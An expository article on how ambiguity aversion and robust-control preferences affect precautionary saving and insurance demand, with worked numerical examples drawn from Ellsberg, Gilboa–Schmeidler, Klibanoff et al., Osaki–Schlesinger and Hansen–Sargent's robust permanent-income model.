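# Precautionary saving and insurance demand under ambiguity aversion and robust control

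## Risk, ambiguity and the basic reasons to save

Precautionary saving is extra saving because the future is uncertain. A worker who might lose a job sets money aside, a bank whose depositors might leave keeps cash instead of lending it, and a government that might lose its foreign lenders builds up a stock of dollars. The standard economic theory of this behaviour assumes that people know the odds they face. It accounts less well for people who distrust their own estimates of the odds. They often save more, insure more and hold larger reserves than the theory predicts, but sometimes they do less of these things.

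Intuitively, someone who doubts a forecast holds larger reserves because they plan for a somewhat worse version of it, and money is worth most when things go badly. This intuition is incomplete because it leaves open what "worse" means, how much worse the planner's version is, and whether the money set aside will be available in the outcomes the planner fears.

### Known and unknown odds

Risk is uncertainty in which people know the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair die. Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. A person faces two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour, and the person knows nothing about the mix in the second. One ball is drawn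 from each urn, and a correct bet on its colour pays 100 dollars. Most people are indifferent between red and black within either urn, but they prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they pick.

No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits these choices. A bettor who is indifferent between red and black in that urn must give each a probability of one half. Bets on the two urns then have the same chance of winning, so the bettor should not prefer one urn to the other. Ellsberg described the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" rather than a slip. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones with the same average is usually called ambiguity aversion. It is common, but some people prefer the unknown urn.

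### Three models of ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from the thought that the bettor has too little information to settle on one probability distribution. The bettor instead considers a whole set C of them. Each distribution in the set is a prior, and the bettor judges every option by its expected utility under the worst one:

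V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here f is the option (a bet or a saving plan), u is utility and E_P is the average under prior P. These are called maxmin preferences. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the bettor thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A bet on red is then worth 0.2. A bet on black is also worth 0.2, because the worst prior for black puts the chance of red at 0.8. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, so the bettor prefers it.

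The worst prior therefore depends on what the person holds, which makes hedges especially valuable. If the bettor tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black in the unknown urn, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, and the value of the bet rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this preference for mixing among their axioms and call it uncertainty aversion. Insurance and reserves appeal to an ambiguity-averse person for a similar reason, provided they pay out when the rest of the person's position does badly.

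One difficulty with maxmin is that the set C does two jobs. A large set might mean that the person knows very little, or that the person knows a fair amount and is very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their decision maker attaches a subjective weight μ to each prior π, works out the expected utility of the option under each, and averages these expected utilities after passing them through an increasing function φ:

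V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

The weights μ describe beliefs and the shape of φ describes taste. If φ is a straight line, the person averages the priors and behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. If φ is concave, priors with low expected utility weigh more, and the person is averse to ambiguity. Suppose φ is the square root and the unknown urn has two equally likely priors, a 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of red. The average of the two square roots is 0.67, which is the square root of 0.45, so the bettor values a bet on red as if the chance were known to be 0.45. This bettor still prefers the known urn, but by far less than the maxmin bettor does. Klibanoff and colleagues note that maxmin is the limit as ambiguity aversion grows without bound.

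For saving decisions, these smooth ambiguity preferences need a final step that undoes φ by applying its inverse, φ⁻¹, so that tomorrow's ambiguous prospects and today's utility are in the same units. Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, show that if φ is applied separately to each period without this step, a person can save against an uncertain income even when there is only one prior, and so no ambiguity, and the utility function gives no other reason to save.

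The third model comes from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with plans that perform acceptably when the planner's model is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, connect it with statistical decision theory. The decision maker has a best guess q, the reference model, but does not fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives their criterion as

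V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ R(p‖q) }

where R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, that is, the average under p of log(p/q). It is zero when p and q coincide and grows as they separate. One can picture a malevolent opponent who picks the probabilities after the decision maker has picked the plan, and who pays a price θ for each unit of distance from q. The distribution the opponent settles on is the worst-case model. A high θ makes distortion expensive and corresponds to a good deal of trust in q. With θ infinite, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

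For the unknown urn, take q to be one half and θ to be 1. The worst-case model puts the chance of red at 0.27, and after adding back the penalty, a bet on red is worth 0.38. The worst-case model multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by exp(−u/θ) and rescales, which shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Maxmin also uses a penalty, but a cruder one that is zero for every prior inside C and infinite for every distribution outside it. Under the criterion with parameter θ, which economists call multiplier preferences, ambiguity aversion stays the same as a person becomes better off, while the smooth model leaves open how it changes. This difference matters for saving later on.

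### Saving when the odds are known

Known risk can be enough to explain why people save against an uncertain income, without any of these models. The size of its effect on saving is the benchmark for measuring any effect of ambiguity.

The idea goes back to Keynes and Hicks, as Heinzel and Peter, in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, recount, and Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo gave it formal treatments in 1968 and 1970. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, uses a consumer who lives for two periods. The consumer has total expected resources w, spends c today, and leaves the rest for tomorrow, when a random shock y with an average of zero arrives. The consumer chooses c to maximise u(c) + E[v(w − c + y)], where u and v are the utility of spending today and tomorrow. At the best choice,

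u′(c) = E[v′(w − c + y)]

The left side is marginal utility today, the satisfaction lost by giving up one more unit of spending. The right side is the expected satisfaction from having that unit tomorrow. Risk can change saving only by changing the right side, and whether it does depends on the shape of marginal utility. If marginal utility is convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly as spending rises, a bad shock raises it by more than an equally large good shock lowers it. Risk then raises expected marginal utility, and the consumer saves more. This convexity (a positive third derivative of utility) is called prudence.

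Consider a household that earns 100 today and either 150 or 50 tomorrow, with equal odds. The interest rate is zero and the household values tomorrow's utility as much as today's. The example deliberately removes the other common reasons to save: there is no return to earn, no special patience, and no expected fall in income to prepare for. Let utility be logarithmic, so that marginal utility is one divided by spending. If the household saves nothing, marginal utility today is 0.0100. Tomorrow it is either 0.0067 or 0.0200, an average of 0.0133. A unit of money is worth a third more tomorrow than today, and the household should move some there. Saving an amount s is optimal when

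1/(100 − s) = ½ · 1/(150 + s) + ½ · 1/(50 + s)

which reduces to s² + 100s − 1250 = 0 and gives s ≈ 11.2. The household spends 88.8 today, and tomorrow either 161.2 or 61.2. With a sure 100 tomorrow it would save nothing.

If the household instead has quadratic utility, c − c²/400, its marginal utility is 1 − c/200, a straight line. Marginal utility is 0.25 at an income of 150 and 0.75 at 50, and the average, 0.5, equals its value at 100. Risk therefore leaves the right side of the condition unchanged, and the household saves 0, just as it would with a certain income of 100. Osaki and Schlesinger use the same set-up, with no interest and no impatience, and add the remaining case, in which marginal utility is concave and the household borrows in response to risk.

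The quadratic household dislikes the risk almost as much as the logarithmic one. It would give up as much as 12.1 of its resources for a guaranteed 100 tomorrow, and the logarithmic household would give up 12.2. Yet the logarithmic household saves 11.2 and the quadratic household saves nothing. Kimball distinguishes risk aversion, which is how much a person dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if possible, from prudence, the tendency to "prepare and forearm oneself" against it. Risk aversion depends on the curvature of utility and is measured by −v″/v′, while prudence depends on the curvature of marginal utility and is measured by −v‴/v″.

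The prudence index also measures how strongly the household reacts to risk. For a small risk, the household cuts today's spending about as much as it would for a sure loss equal to the index times half the variance of the risk. With logarithmic utility and two equally likely outcomes, the rule is exact. At the chosen level of saving, the equivalent loss is 22.5, so the household acts as though tomorrow's income were a sure 77.5 instead of 100 and saves 11.2 to spread the shortfall evenly over the two periods. This loss is nearly double what the household would pay to eliminate the risk. Kimball proves that the equivalent loss exceeds that payment whenever absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, which most economists consider the normal case.

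Precautionary saving depends on the variance of income, so small risks have little effect on it. If tomorrow's income is 125 or 75, half the original spread, saving drops from 11.2 to 3.0. Wealth also reduces precautionary saving. With an extra 100 at the start, the household with logarithmic utility would spend 150 in each period if its income were certain. Facing the 150-or-50 gamble, it spends 142.1 today, so 7.9 of its saving is precautionary.

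A two-period model is too short to describe the very poor, however. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll, 2023) studies households that live through many periods, face both temporary and permanent shocks, and under certain conditions aim for a target ratio of wealth to income. In models of this kind, households that are neither poor nor rich react most strongly to greater uncertainty. Poor households have urgent needs and little room to cut back, and a less certain wage poses little danger to the consumption of the rich.

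Prudence does not guarantee extra saving when prices, rather than income, are uncertain, as Janiak and Rojas King (2024) show in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*. Suppose the logarithmic household has a sure 100 in money tomorrow but does not know the price level P. Its utility tomorrow is log(100 + s) − log P, and because the price term is separate from the saving term, it does not affect the choice of s. Savings are useful as a precaution only to the extent that they keep their value when they are needed, and inflation erodes them along with income. The household that saved 11.2 against an uncertain wage therefore saves nothing against uncertain inflation.

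### Moving resources to where they are scarce

Household saving, insurance, bank cash and foreign-exchange reserves involve much the same decision, although their literatures are largely separate. Someone gives up resources at one date or in one outcome to have them at a later date or in a worse outcome. The exchange is worth making if probability-weighted marginal utility is higher where the resources arrive than where they leave, after allowing for the cost of moving them. A saver gives up resources today and has them tomorrow in every outcome, while an insurance buyer pays the premium in every outcome and receives a payment only in the bad one. A bank that keeps cash gives up interest on loans so that it can pay depositors if they run, and a central bank that holds dollars gives up better-paying investments so that the country can still pay for imports if foreign credit stops.

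Insurance and saving can substitute for each other. Suppose the 150-or-50 household can buy insurance at a fair price, giving up one unit in the good outcome for each unit it receives in the bad one. It swaps 50, has 100 either way, and no longer saves. The quadratic household makes the same trade, since fair insurance appeals to anyone who is risk-averse, even without prudence. Insurance can reduce saving even at a steep price. If the logarithmic household pays 12.2, the most it is willing to pay, it is no better off than before, but it spends 93.9 today instead of 88.8 because it no longer needs a buffer.

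Ambiguity affects this comparison mainly through the probability weights. A household that is unsure whether the odds of earning 50 are even tends to give that outcome more than half the weight, so it places more value on money received in that outcome. The same argument applies readily to self-insurance, which means paying now to make a possible loss smaller. It applies much less readily to self-protection, which means paying now to make the loss less likely, because that spending doesn't reduce the loss if it happens anyway.

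## When uncertainty about income makes people save more

The household that earns 100 today and either 150 or 50 tomorrow saves 11.2 if it knows that the odds are even. Suppose it knows only that the chance of the low income lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. With maxmin preferences, it judges each amount of saving by the worst of these priors. An income of 50 is worse than one of 150 however much the household has saved, so the worst prior is always the one with a 0.6 chance of 50. The household therefore chooses its saving as if it knew that chance to be the true one:

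1/(100 − s) = 0.4 · 1/(150 + s) + 0.6 · 1/(50 + s)

This reduces to s² + 105s − 1750 = 0, and saving rises from 11.2 to 14.6.

The household with quadratic utility, which saves nothing when the odds are even, now saves 5. Its marginal utility is linear, so it responds only to expected income, which is 90 under the worst prior instead of 100. It spreads the shortfall of 10 evenly over the two periods. None of this saving comes from prudence, and an observer could not distinguish the household from one that was certain of earning 90.

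The logarithmic household also saves 5 for the shortfall, and it saves another 9.6 as a precaution against risk. This precautionary amount is less than the original 11.2 because income under the worst prior has a slightly lower variance (2,400 instead of 2,500) and its larger deviation from the average is upward (60 above, 40 below). Ambiguity therefore adds 3.4 to the prudent household's saving, less than the 5 it adds for the household without prudence.

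### Doubt about the average and doubt about the spread

A small doubt about average income matters more than a small known risk. Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, show that under maxmin preferences ambiguity about a mean lowers welfare in proportion to its size, whereas a known risk lowers it in proportion to the variance, which is tiny for small risks. Saving in our example follows the same pattern. If the chance of the low income lies between 0.45 and 0.55, half the original range, the quadratic household saves 2.5, half as much as before. But halving the spread of the known gamble cut the logarithmic household's saving by almost three quarters. Ilut and Schneider also separate the taste for risk from the taste for steady spending over time. Under the original range, a maxmin household that was indifferent to risk but liked steady spending would still plan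 on an income of 90 and save 5.

Ambiguity can also be about the spread of income rather than its average. Suppose tomorrow's income is 100 + d or 100 − d with even odds, and the household knows only that d lies between 25 and 75. Any risk-averse maxmin household plans as if d were 75. The quadratic household's saving returns to 0, because its expected marginal utility is the same for every d. The logarithmic household saves 22.9, compared with 16.1 if it gave spreads of 25 and 75 equal weight.

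Under multiplier preferences, the household cannot confine its doubts to the spread of income in this way. The imagined opponent can shift probability from any good outcome to any bad one, so it lowers expected income even if the reference model's mean is correct. If the reference model gives equal odds to incomes of 150 and 50, and θ is 100, the household with quadratic utility acts as if the low income had a probability of 0.62 and saves 5.8. The consumer in Hansen and Sargent's infinite-horizon model also has quadratic utility and saves for the same reason.

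### Two effects in the smooth model

The smooth model introduces an effect that maxmin lacks. Let the household give weight μᵢ to prior i, and let Uᵢ(s) be tomorrow's expected utility under that prior when it saves s. It maximises

u(100 − s) + N(s), where N(s) = φ⁻¹( Σ μᵢ φ(Uᵢ(s)) )

N is a certainty equivalent. If every prior gave an expected utility of exactly N, the household would be as well off as it is with the priors it has. The definition can also be written as φ(N) = Σ μᵢ φ(Uᵢ). Differentiating both sides with respect to s gives the benefit of saving one more unit, and the best choice sets this equal to the cost today:

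u′(100 − s) = Σ μᵢ φ′(Uᵢ) Mᵢ / φ′(N)

Here Mᵢ is expected marginal utility tomorrow under prior i. If φ is linear, the φ′ terms cancel, leaving Kimball's condition for a known risk.

Gierlinger and Gollier (2010), in *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion*, rewrite the right side as a product:

u′(100 − s) = a · Σ μ*ᵢ Mᵢ

with μ*ᵢ = μᵢ φ′(Uᵢ) / Σ μⱼ φ′(Uⱼ) and a = Σ μⱼ φ′(Uⱼ) / φ′(N)

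The distorted weights μ* add up to one and shift weight towards the bad priors, because φ′ is larger where expected utility is lower. Gierlinger and Gollier call this the pessimism effect. The factor a multiplies the benefit of saving equally under every prior, much as a change in the discount factor would, and this can be called the future-weight effect.

When φ(U) = −exp(−κU), a is exactly 1, so ambiguity aversion changes saving only through pessimism. Suppose the logarithmic household gives equal weight to a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of the low income. If κ is 5, it puts a weight of 0.72 on the worse prior, acts as if the chance were 0.544, and saves 12.8. This is more than the 11.2 saved by a household that averages the priors and less than the 14.6 saved by the maxmin household.

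The future-weight effect is less intuitive. Suen (2022), in *Precautionary Saving Behaviour under Ambiguity*, interprets a as the amount by which N rises when expected utility rises by one small unit under every prior. N equals the average of the Uᵢ minus an ambiguity premium, which is roughly proportional to absolute ambiguity aversion, A(U) = −φ″(U)/φ′(U). If A falls as expected utility rises, the premium shrinks, so N rises by more than one unit and a exceeds 1. The household then has an additional reason to save, because being better off tomorrow makes the ambiguity easier to bear. If A is constant, the premium stays the same and a is 1. If A rises with expected utility, the premium grows and offsets part of the benefit of saving, so a is below 1.

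Gierlinger and Gollier prove that a is at least 1 whenever A does not increase. The slope of φ′ as a function of φ is φ″/φ′, or −A, so this function is convex exactly when A does not increase. When it is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of φ′ over the priors is at least φ′(N), and therefore that a is at least 1.

### Decreasing, constant and increasing ambiguity aversion

If utility is quadratic and the household is sure of its average income, only the future-weight effect remains. Expected marginal utility is the same under every prior, so it does not matter how the household weighs them. Osaki and Schlesinger prove that in this case saving is positive if absolute ambiguity aversion is decreasing, zero if it is constant and negative if it is increasing.

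The example with an unknown spread illustrates these cases. Suppose the household gives equal weight to d = 25 and d = 75. If it saves nothing, its expected utility is 73.4 with the narrow spread and 60.9 with the wide one. Its saving depends on φ as follows.

| φ(U) | Absolute ambiguity aversion A(U) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| −U⁻⁹ | 10/U, decreasing | 1.5 |
| −exp(−κU) | κ, constant | 0 |
| U − U²/200 | 1/(100 − U), increasing | −0.9 |
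| −(100 − U)³ | 2/(100 − U), increasing | −1.6 |

All four households dislike ambiguity, but two of them respond to it by borrowing. The maxmin household's saving of 0 also fits the pattern, because maxmin is the limit of the constant case as κ goes to infinity. The amounts saved or borrowed are small compared with the 5 that the quadratic household saves when its average income is uncertain, so the future-weight effect is much weaker than the other effect in this example.

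It is unclear which case describes people best. Gierlinger and Gollier favour decreasing aversion by analogy with decreasing risk aversion. Osaki and Schlesinger point out that many models of ambiguity besides multiplier preferences imply constant aversion. Those models have no future-weight effect.

### Why prudence is not enough

Osaki and Schlesinger conclude that someone who is prudent towards both risk and ambiguity can save less under uncertainty than with a certain income. Prudence towards risk is a positive u‴, and the obvious counterpart for ambiguity is a positive φ‴, but this is too weak to guarantee more saving. In the last row of the table, φ is −(100 − U)³, which has a third derivative of 6, and the household still borrows 1.6. Making its marginal utility slightly convex would give it a little prudence towards risk as well, but would offset only part of that borrowing.

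The household needs decreasing A, which requires −φ‴/φ″ to exceed −φ″/φ′. The convexity of φ′ must be strong relative to the aversion itself. This is Kimball's comparison of prudence with risk aversion, applied to priors rather than incomes.

Writers use the term "ambiguity prudence" in different ways. Baillon (2017), in *Prudence with Respect to Ambiguity*, defines it through choices, without relying on any one model, and finds that multiplier preferences imply it. Osaki and Schlesinger, following Baillon's terminology, use it for a positive φ‴ in the smooth model. Berger (2014), in *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, ties it to the extra saving that ambiguity causes. In the companion paper *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (2014), Berger equates it with non-increasing absolute ambiguity aversion and notes that this is a stronger condition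 than a positive φ‴. Survey evidence that people are ambiguity-prudent in Baillon's sense therefore does not show that they meet Berger's condition for saving.

### When pessimism lowers saving

Decreasing ambiguity aversion determines the direction of the future-weight effect, but the pessimism effect can still reduce saving. Putting more weight on bad priors raises saving only if extra money is worth more under those priors, which is not true of every bad prior.

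Suppose the logarithmic household is unsure which of two descriptions of tomorrow's income is right. Under the first, it will receive 90 for certain. Under the second, it has an 85 per cent chance of 160 and a 15 per cent chance of 10. The gamble has the higher expected utility (4.66 against 4.50), but it also has the higher expected marginal utility (0.0203 against 0.0111) because income might be only 10. If the household gives the two descriptions equal weight and averages them, it saves 10.4, mostly to guard against that low income. A maxmin household plans for the description with the lower expected utility, which is the certain 90, and saves only 5. Ambiguity aversion roughly halves saving in this example because the household plans as if an income of 10 were impossible.

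Osaki and Schlesinger exclude such cases by requiring that the priors can be ranked by stochastic dominance. One prior dominates another in the first-order sense if, for every level of income, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that level. It dominates in the second-order sense if every risk-averse person with increasing utility finds it at least as good. Risk aversion is enough to make marginal utility higher under the worse prior in the first-order case, but the second-order case also requires prudence. The priors with a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of the low income can be ranked in the first-order sense, and those with spreads of 25 and 75 in the second-order sense. The sure 90 and the gamble can't be ranked in either sense, because the gamble has a higher average but a lower minimum. Osaki and Schlesinger prove that ambiguity raises saving above its level under the averaged probabilities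 if the priors have a suitable ranking and absolute ambiguity aversion is constant or decreasing.

Berger's letter gives conditions that do not need a ranking. In Suen's summary of one of them, ambiguity raises saving if absolute ambiguity aversion is decreasing and u is either linear or exponential. Linear utility gives every prior the same marginal utility, so only the future-weight effect remains. With exponential utility, u(c) = −exp(−bc), marginal utility is −b times utility, so a prior with lower expected utility has higher expected marginal utility. The conflict between the sure 90 and the gamble could then not arise. Another of Berger's conditions applies when the chance of one outcome is ambiguous but the relative odds of all the others are known. Ambiguity then raises saving if ambiguity aversion is non-increasing and the saver is prudent towards risk. An example is a worker who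 doubts only the official estimate of the chance of redundancy, not what would happen otherwise.

With increasing absolute ambiguity aversion, the two effects work in opposite directions, but the pessimism effect can still be larger. Osaki and Schlesinger give an example with exponential utility and φ(U) = −(−U)², where U is negative. Saving always rises in this example, even though absolute ambiguity aversion is increasing.

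Gierlinger and Gollier study a case in which both effects can be measured. They find the interest rate at which people would be content with a path of consumption that they cannot change, so a stronger wish to save lowers the rate. People do not know the average growth rate of consumption, and their beliefs about it follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₀. The function φ has constant relative ambiguity aversion η, which is A multiplied by the absolute value of expected utility. If relative risk aversion is 2, their formulas imply that pessimism lowers the annual rate for a horizon of t years by 2ησ₀²t, while the future-weight effect raises it by ½ησ₀²t.

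If η is 2, σ₀ is one percentage point and the horizon is 50 years, pessimism lowers the rate by 2 percentage points and the future-weight effect raises it by half a point, for a net fall of 1.5 points. The fall grows with the horizon because an error about the growth rate compounds. The future-weight effect works against saving here because absolute ambiguity aversion increases as people become richer. This follows from assuming constant relative ambiguity aversion when relative risk aversion is 2, since utility is then −1/c, a negative number that approaches zero as consumption rises. A modeller who picks this common form for convenience may not notice that implication.

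### The place of φ in the formula

These results assume that φ applies to tomorrow's expected utilities alone and that φ⁻¹ then undoes it. Other arrangements change the conditions considerably.

If φ transforms each period's utility separately and the formula omits φ⁻¹, then φ′(N) no longer appears in the condition for saving. Osaki and Schlesinger, drawing on an example of Baillon's, note that a positive u‴ and a positive φ‴ are then enough for precautionary saving. For example, when average income under every prior equals today's income of 100, prudence towards risk makes marginal utility under each prior at least as high as at a sure 100. A φ′ that is decreasing and convex makes the average of φ′ at least as high too, so saving a little more raises future welfare by more than it lowers welfare today. However, this formula also produces the anomaly described earlier, in which people save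 with neither ambiguity nor prudence towards risk.

Peter (2019), in *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity*, uses utility that is not separable over time. Here φ applies to expected lifetime utility, with today's spending inside it. For each prior, φ′ then multiplies the cost of saving as well as the benefit. The condition for the best choice becomes

Σ μᵢ φ′(Lᵢ) · (benefit under prior i − cost under prior i) = 0

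where Lᵢ is expected lifetime utility under prior i. Multiplying every φ′ by the same number changes nothing, so only the relative weights matter and the future-weight effect disappears. In the example with an unknown spread, a quadratic household whose lifetime utility is the sum of the two periods' utilities would save 0 whatever the shape of φ. Peter finds that ambiguity raises the saving of ambiguity-averse people without any restriction on the higher derivatives of φ. A convex φ′, which is not sufficient in Berger's model, is not even necessary in this one.

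Whether aversion is decreasing, constant or increasing therefore matters for saving because economists chose to model tomorrow's ambiguity separately from today's spending. This choice is useful because it lets them extend the two-period model recursively to many periods. But it would be unwise to treat a prediction that rests on the future-weight effect alone as a firm feature of ambiguity aversion.

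Suen separates the household's preferences further, with one function for risk (u), another for ambiguity (v) and a third for steady spending over time. The function φ turns u into v, and the household is averse to ambiguity if v is more concave than u. For example, the logarithmic household with a κ of 5 has a relative aversion to known risk of only 1, but it treats differences between priors as an expected-utility maximiser with relative risk aversion of 6 would treat risk.

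Suen also distinguishes two benchmarks for saving under ambiguity: saving with a certain income and saving with the averaged probabilities. Saving under ambiguity can exceed the first without exceeding the second. The household facing a sure 90 or a gamble has an average income of 113.75 over the two descriptions. If it received that amount for certain, it would borrow 6.9. It saves 10.4 with the averaged probabilities and 5 with maxmin preferences, so ambiguity reduces its saving even though uncertainty as a whole increases it.

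The conditions for saving to exceed the certain-income benchmark are fairly mild. Suen proves that people save at least as much under ambiguity as with a certain income if u and v both have decreasing absolute risk aversion and some regularity conditions hold. This result doesn't require people to be averse to ambiguity. To show that saving exceeds the averaged-probability benchmark in general, Suen, like Osaki and Schlesinger, assumes a ranking of the priors and decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion.

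Suen also finds positive saving with quadratic u and no prudence towards risk. This does not contradict the households in the table that borrow, because the result requires v′ to be convex and the function for the taste for steady spending to be at least as strongly curved as v. These conditions rule out the standard smooth model, where one function governs both risk and time. Here, uncertainty lowers the value the household places on tomorrow's spending, so the household wants to move more resources to tomorrow, as if it had become more patient.

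### More aversion and more ambiguity

A household that is more averse to ambiguity may save less in response to it. In the table of quadratic households, the one with φ(U) = −(100 − U)³ has exactly twice the ambiguity aversion of the one with φ(U) = U − U²/200 at every level of expected utility, yet it borrows more. Increasing aversion can even reverse a household's response to ambiguity.

Osaki and Schlesinger restore the expected result, that greater ambiguity aversion raises saving, for constant absolute ambiguity aversion, provided that the household is prudent towards risk and stochastic dominance ranks the priors. Greater aversion then changes only the weights on the priors, shifting them steadily towards the worse ones. Greater aversion also raises saving in Peter's model. The amounts below are for the household with logarithmic utility, with equal weight on the two priors and φ(U)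 = −exp(−κU).

| Ambiguity aversion | Chance of low income 0.4 or 0.6 | Chance of low income 0.3 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| κ = 5 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| κ = 20 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Maxmin | 14.6 | 17.6 |

Raising κ above 20 has hardly any further effect, because the household already plans almost entirely for the worse prior. Above that level, the range of priors it considers matters far more than its attitude to them.

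Moving from the left column to the right makes income more ambiguous without changing the average probability. Kajii and Xue (2016), in *Precautionary Saving with Changing Income Ambiguity*, study this kind of change in general. Most results in the field compare ambiguity with no ambiguity, so they are of little use for studying a worker whose already uncertain prospects become harder to judge. In Kajii and Xue's definition, a signal tells the household which prior is correct, but arrives too late to affect its saving. One situation is more ambiguous than another if its signal is more informative about income. The more informative signal spreads out the weights over priors while preserving their average, so the household sees a wider range of possible priors but the overall distribution of income stays the same.

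Their household maximises v(today's spending) + β Σ μᵢ φ(Uᵢ), where v is utility today and β is the discount factor. This objective has no φ⁻¹. They assume that the household is averse to ambiguity and not imprudent towards risk or ambiguity (u‴ ≥ 0 and φ‴ ≥ 0). They also assume that a prior with higher expected utility than another never has higher expected marginal utility, a condition they call Risk Comonotonicity. Under these assumptions, more ambiguity never reduces saving.

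The proof replaces one prior with two that average out to it. The benefit of saving then depends on the average of φ′(Uᵢ)Mᵢ over the new pair. Both φ′(Uᵢ) and Mᵢ are higher for the worse prior, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Since φ′ is convex, its average over the pair is at least its value at the original prior. The benefit of saving therefore cannot fall, and the cost of saving is unchanged.

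Leaving out φ⁻¹ is less of a problem here than in the comparison between ambiguity-averse people and others, because the same household, with the same φ, appears on both sides. Restoring it makes the proof much harder because it brings back the denominator φ′(N), which also changes as the priors spread out. If the household starts with no ambiguity, the starting value of a is 1 and the comparison is manageable, which is why Berger's approach works. If it starts with some ambiguity and then faces more, both values of a may differ from 1, and Kajii and Xue doubt that an equally general result exists. In Peter's model, people who perceive greater ambiguity save more if the relative prudence of φ is at most 2.

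Risk Comonotonicity is hard to relax. If it fails at some positive amount of saving, Kajii and Xue show that greater ambiguity lowers saving for some φ and some level of income today. They use a φ′ that is only slightly convex, so the gain from the second step of the proof is too small to offset the loss from the first. The sure 90 and the gamble violate the condition. A maxmin household saves 10.4 when it knows it faces the average of the two, but cuts its saving to 5 if it then learns that one of the two descriptions must be right, but not which.

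## The robust permanent-income model

The quadratic household saves when it doubts its average income, although known risk has no effect on its saving. In the two-period model, a mistake about income can hurt the household only once, but over a longer life a small error in the expected path of income can compound into a large one. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) studies this longer case by adding the malevolent opponent of robust control to the permanent-income model, the standard quadratic model of saving over a long life.

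### The consumer who trusts the model

The permanent-income consumer lives indefinitely, borrows and lends freely at a gross interest rate R, and gets utility −(c − b)² from spending c. The constant b is a bliss point, a level of spending beyond which the consumer wants nothing more, and actual spending stays below it. Marginal utility is proportional to the gap m = b − c, which is a straight line in c, so there is no prudence. At the best plan,

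m_t = βR · E_t[m_{t+1}]

The model usually assumes that βR = 1, so that interest exactly compensates for impatience. The consumer then expects to spend the same tomorrow as today, and spending changes only in response to news, a result Robert Hall published in 1978. The consumer spends a constant fraction of total wealth, which is the sum of assets a and the expected discounted value of income y:

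c_t = (1 − β) · ( a_t + E_t[ y_t + βy_{t+1} + β²y_{t+2} + … ] )

If β is 0.95, a permanent raise of 10 increases spending by 10, but a one-off bonus of 10 increases it by only 0.5, because the consumer saves the rest and spends the interest.

Only expected income appears in this rule, so volatility does not affect saving. Economists call this property certainty equivalence. The consumer can solve the problem as if the future were known and then substitute forecasts for the unknown values.

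### An adversary who shifts the average

Now suppose that the consumer regards the income model as an approximation. An imagined adversary can add an amount v, measured in standard deviations, to the average of each income shock. The consumer chooses spending to maximise, and the adversary chooses v to minimise,

E Σ βᵗ [ −(c_t − b)² + βθv²_{t+1} ]

where the expectation uses the shifted shocks and θv² is the adversary's penalty for distorting the model. Shifting the mean of a normal shock by v standard deviations creates a relative entropy of v²/2, so this θ is half the θ in the earlier formula for multiplier preferences. The literature usually works with the robustness parameter σ = −1/θ. It is zero for a consumer who trusts the model and becomes more negative as distrust grows.

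As in the two-period examples, the quadratic consumer saves more because expected income is lower in the worst-case model. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that a form of certainty equivalence still holds. The consumer solves the problem as if the future were known, then substitutes forecasts from the worst-case model.

Hansen and Sargent (2001) note in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* that this kind of precautionary saving depends on the variance of income shocks, even though marginal utility is linear. This is because the adversary can act only through the shocks. When the shocks are larger, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation changes income by more but is no easier to notice.

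The adversary concentrates on changes that the consumer cannot smooth away. QuantEcon, a project that publishes economics lectures with computer code, gives an example in QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*. Income has a permanent component, whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, and a temporary component, whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.30. The discount factor is 0.95, so a permanent shock changes spending one for one, while only 5 per cent of a temporary shock reaches spending. The variance of the change in spending is therefore

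α² = 0.15² + (0.05 × 0.30)² = 0.022725

Permanent shocks account for 99 per cent of this variance, although they are half as large as the temporary ones. The adversary shifts the permanent shock by ten times as many standard deviations as the temporary one.

The worst-case model is also more persistent than the reference model. Because utility is quadratic, losing a unit of spending hurts more when the consumer is further below the bliss point, so the adversary's best shift is proportional to the gap m. A bad shock widens the gap and so increases the next shift, which widens the gap further. The consumer therefore guards against persistent losses rather than a single large one.

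### The impatience that cancels robustness

Suppose an ordinary consumer, who trusts the model, has a discount factor β with βR = 1. Hansen and colleagues prove that a robust consumer can make exactly the same choices, provided that this consumer is less patient and σ is not too far below zero. The robust consumer's discount factor must be

β̂ = β + σα²β/(1 − β)

which is below β because σ is negative. Distrust makes the robust consumer want to save more, impatience makes the same consumer want to save less, and at this value of β̂ the two effects cancel.

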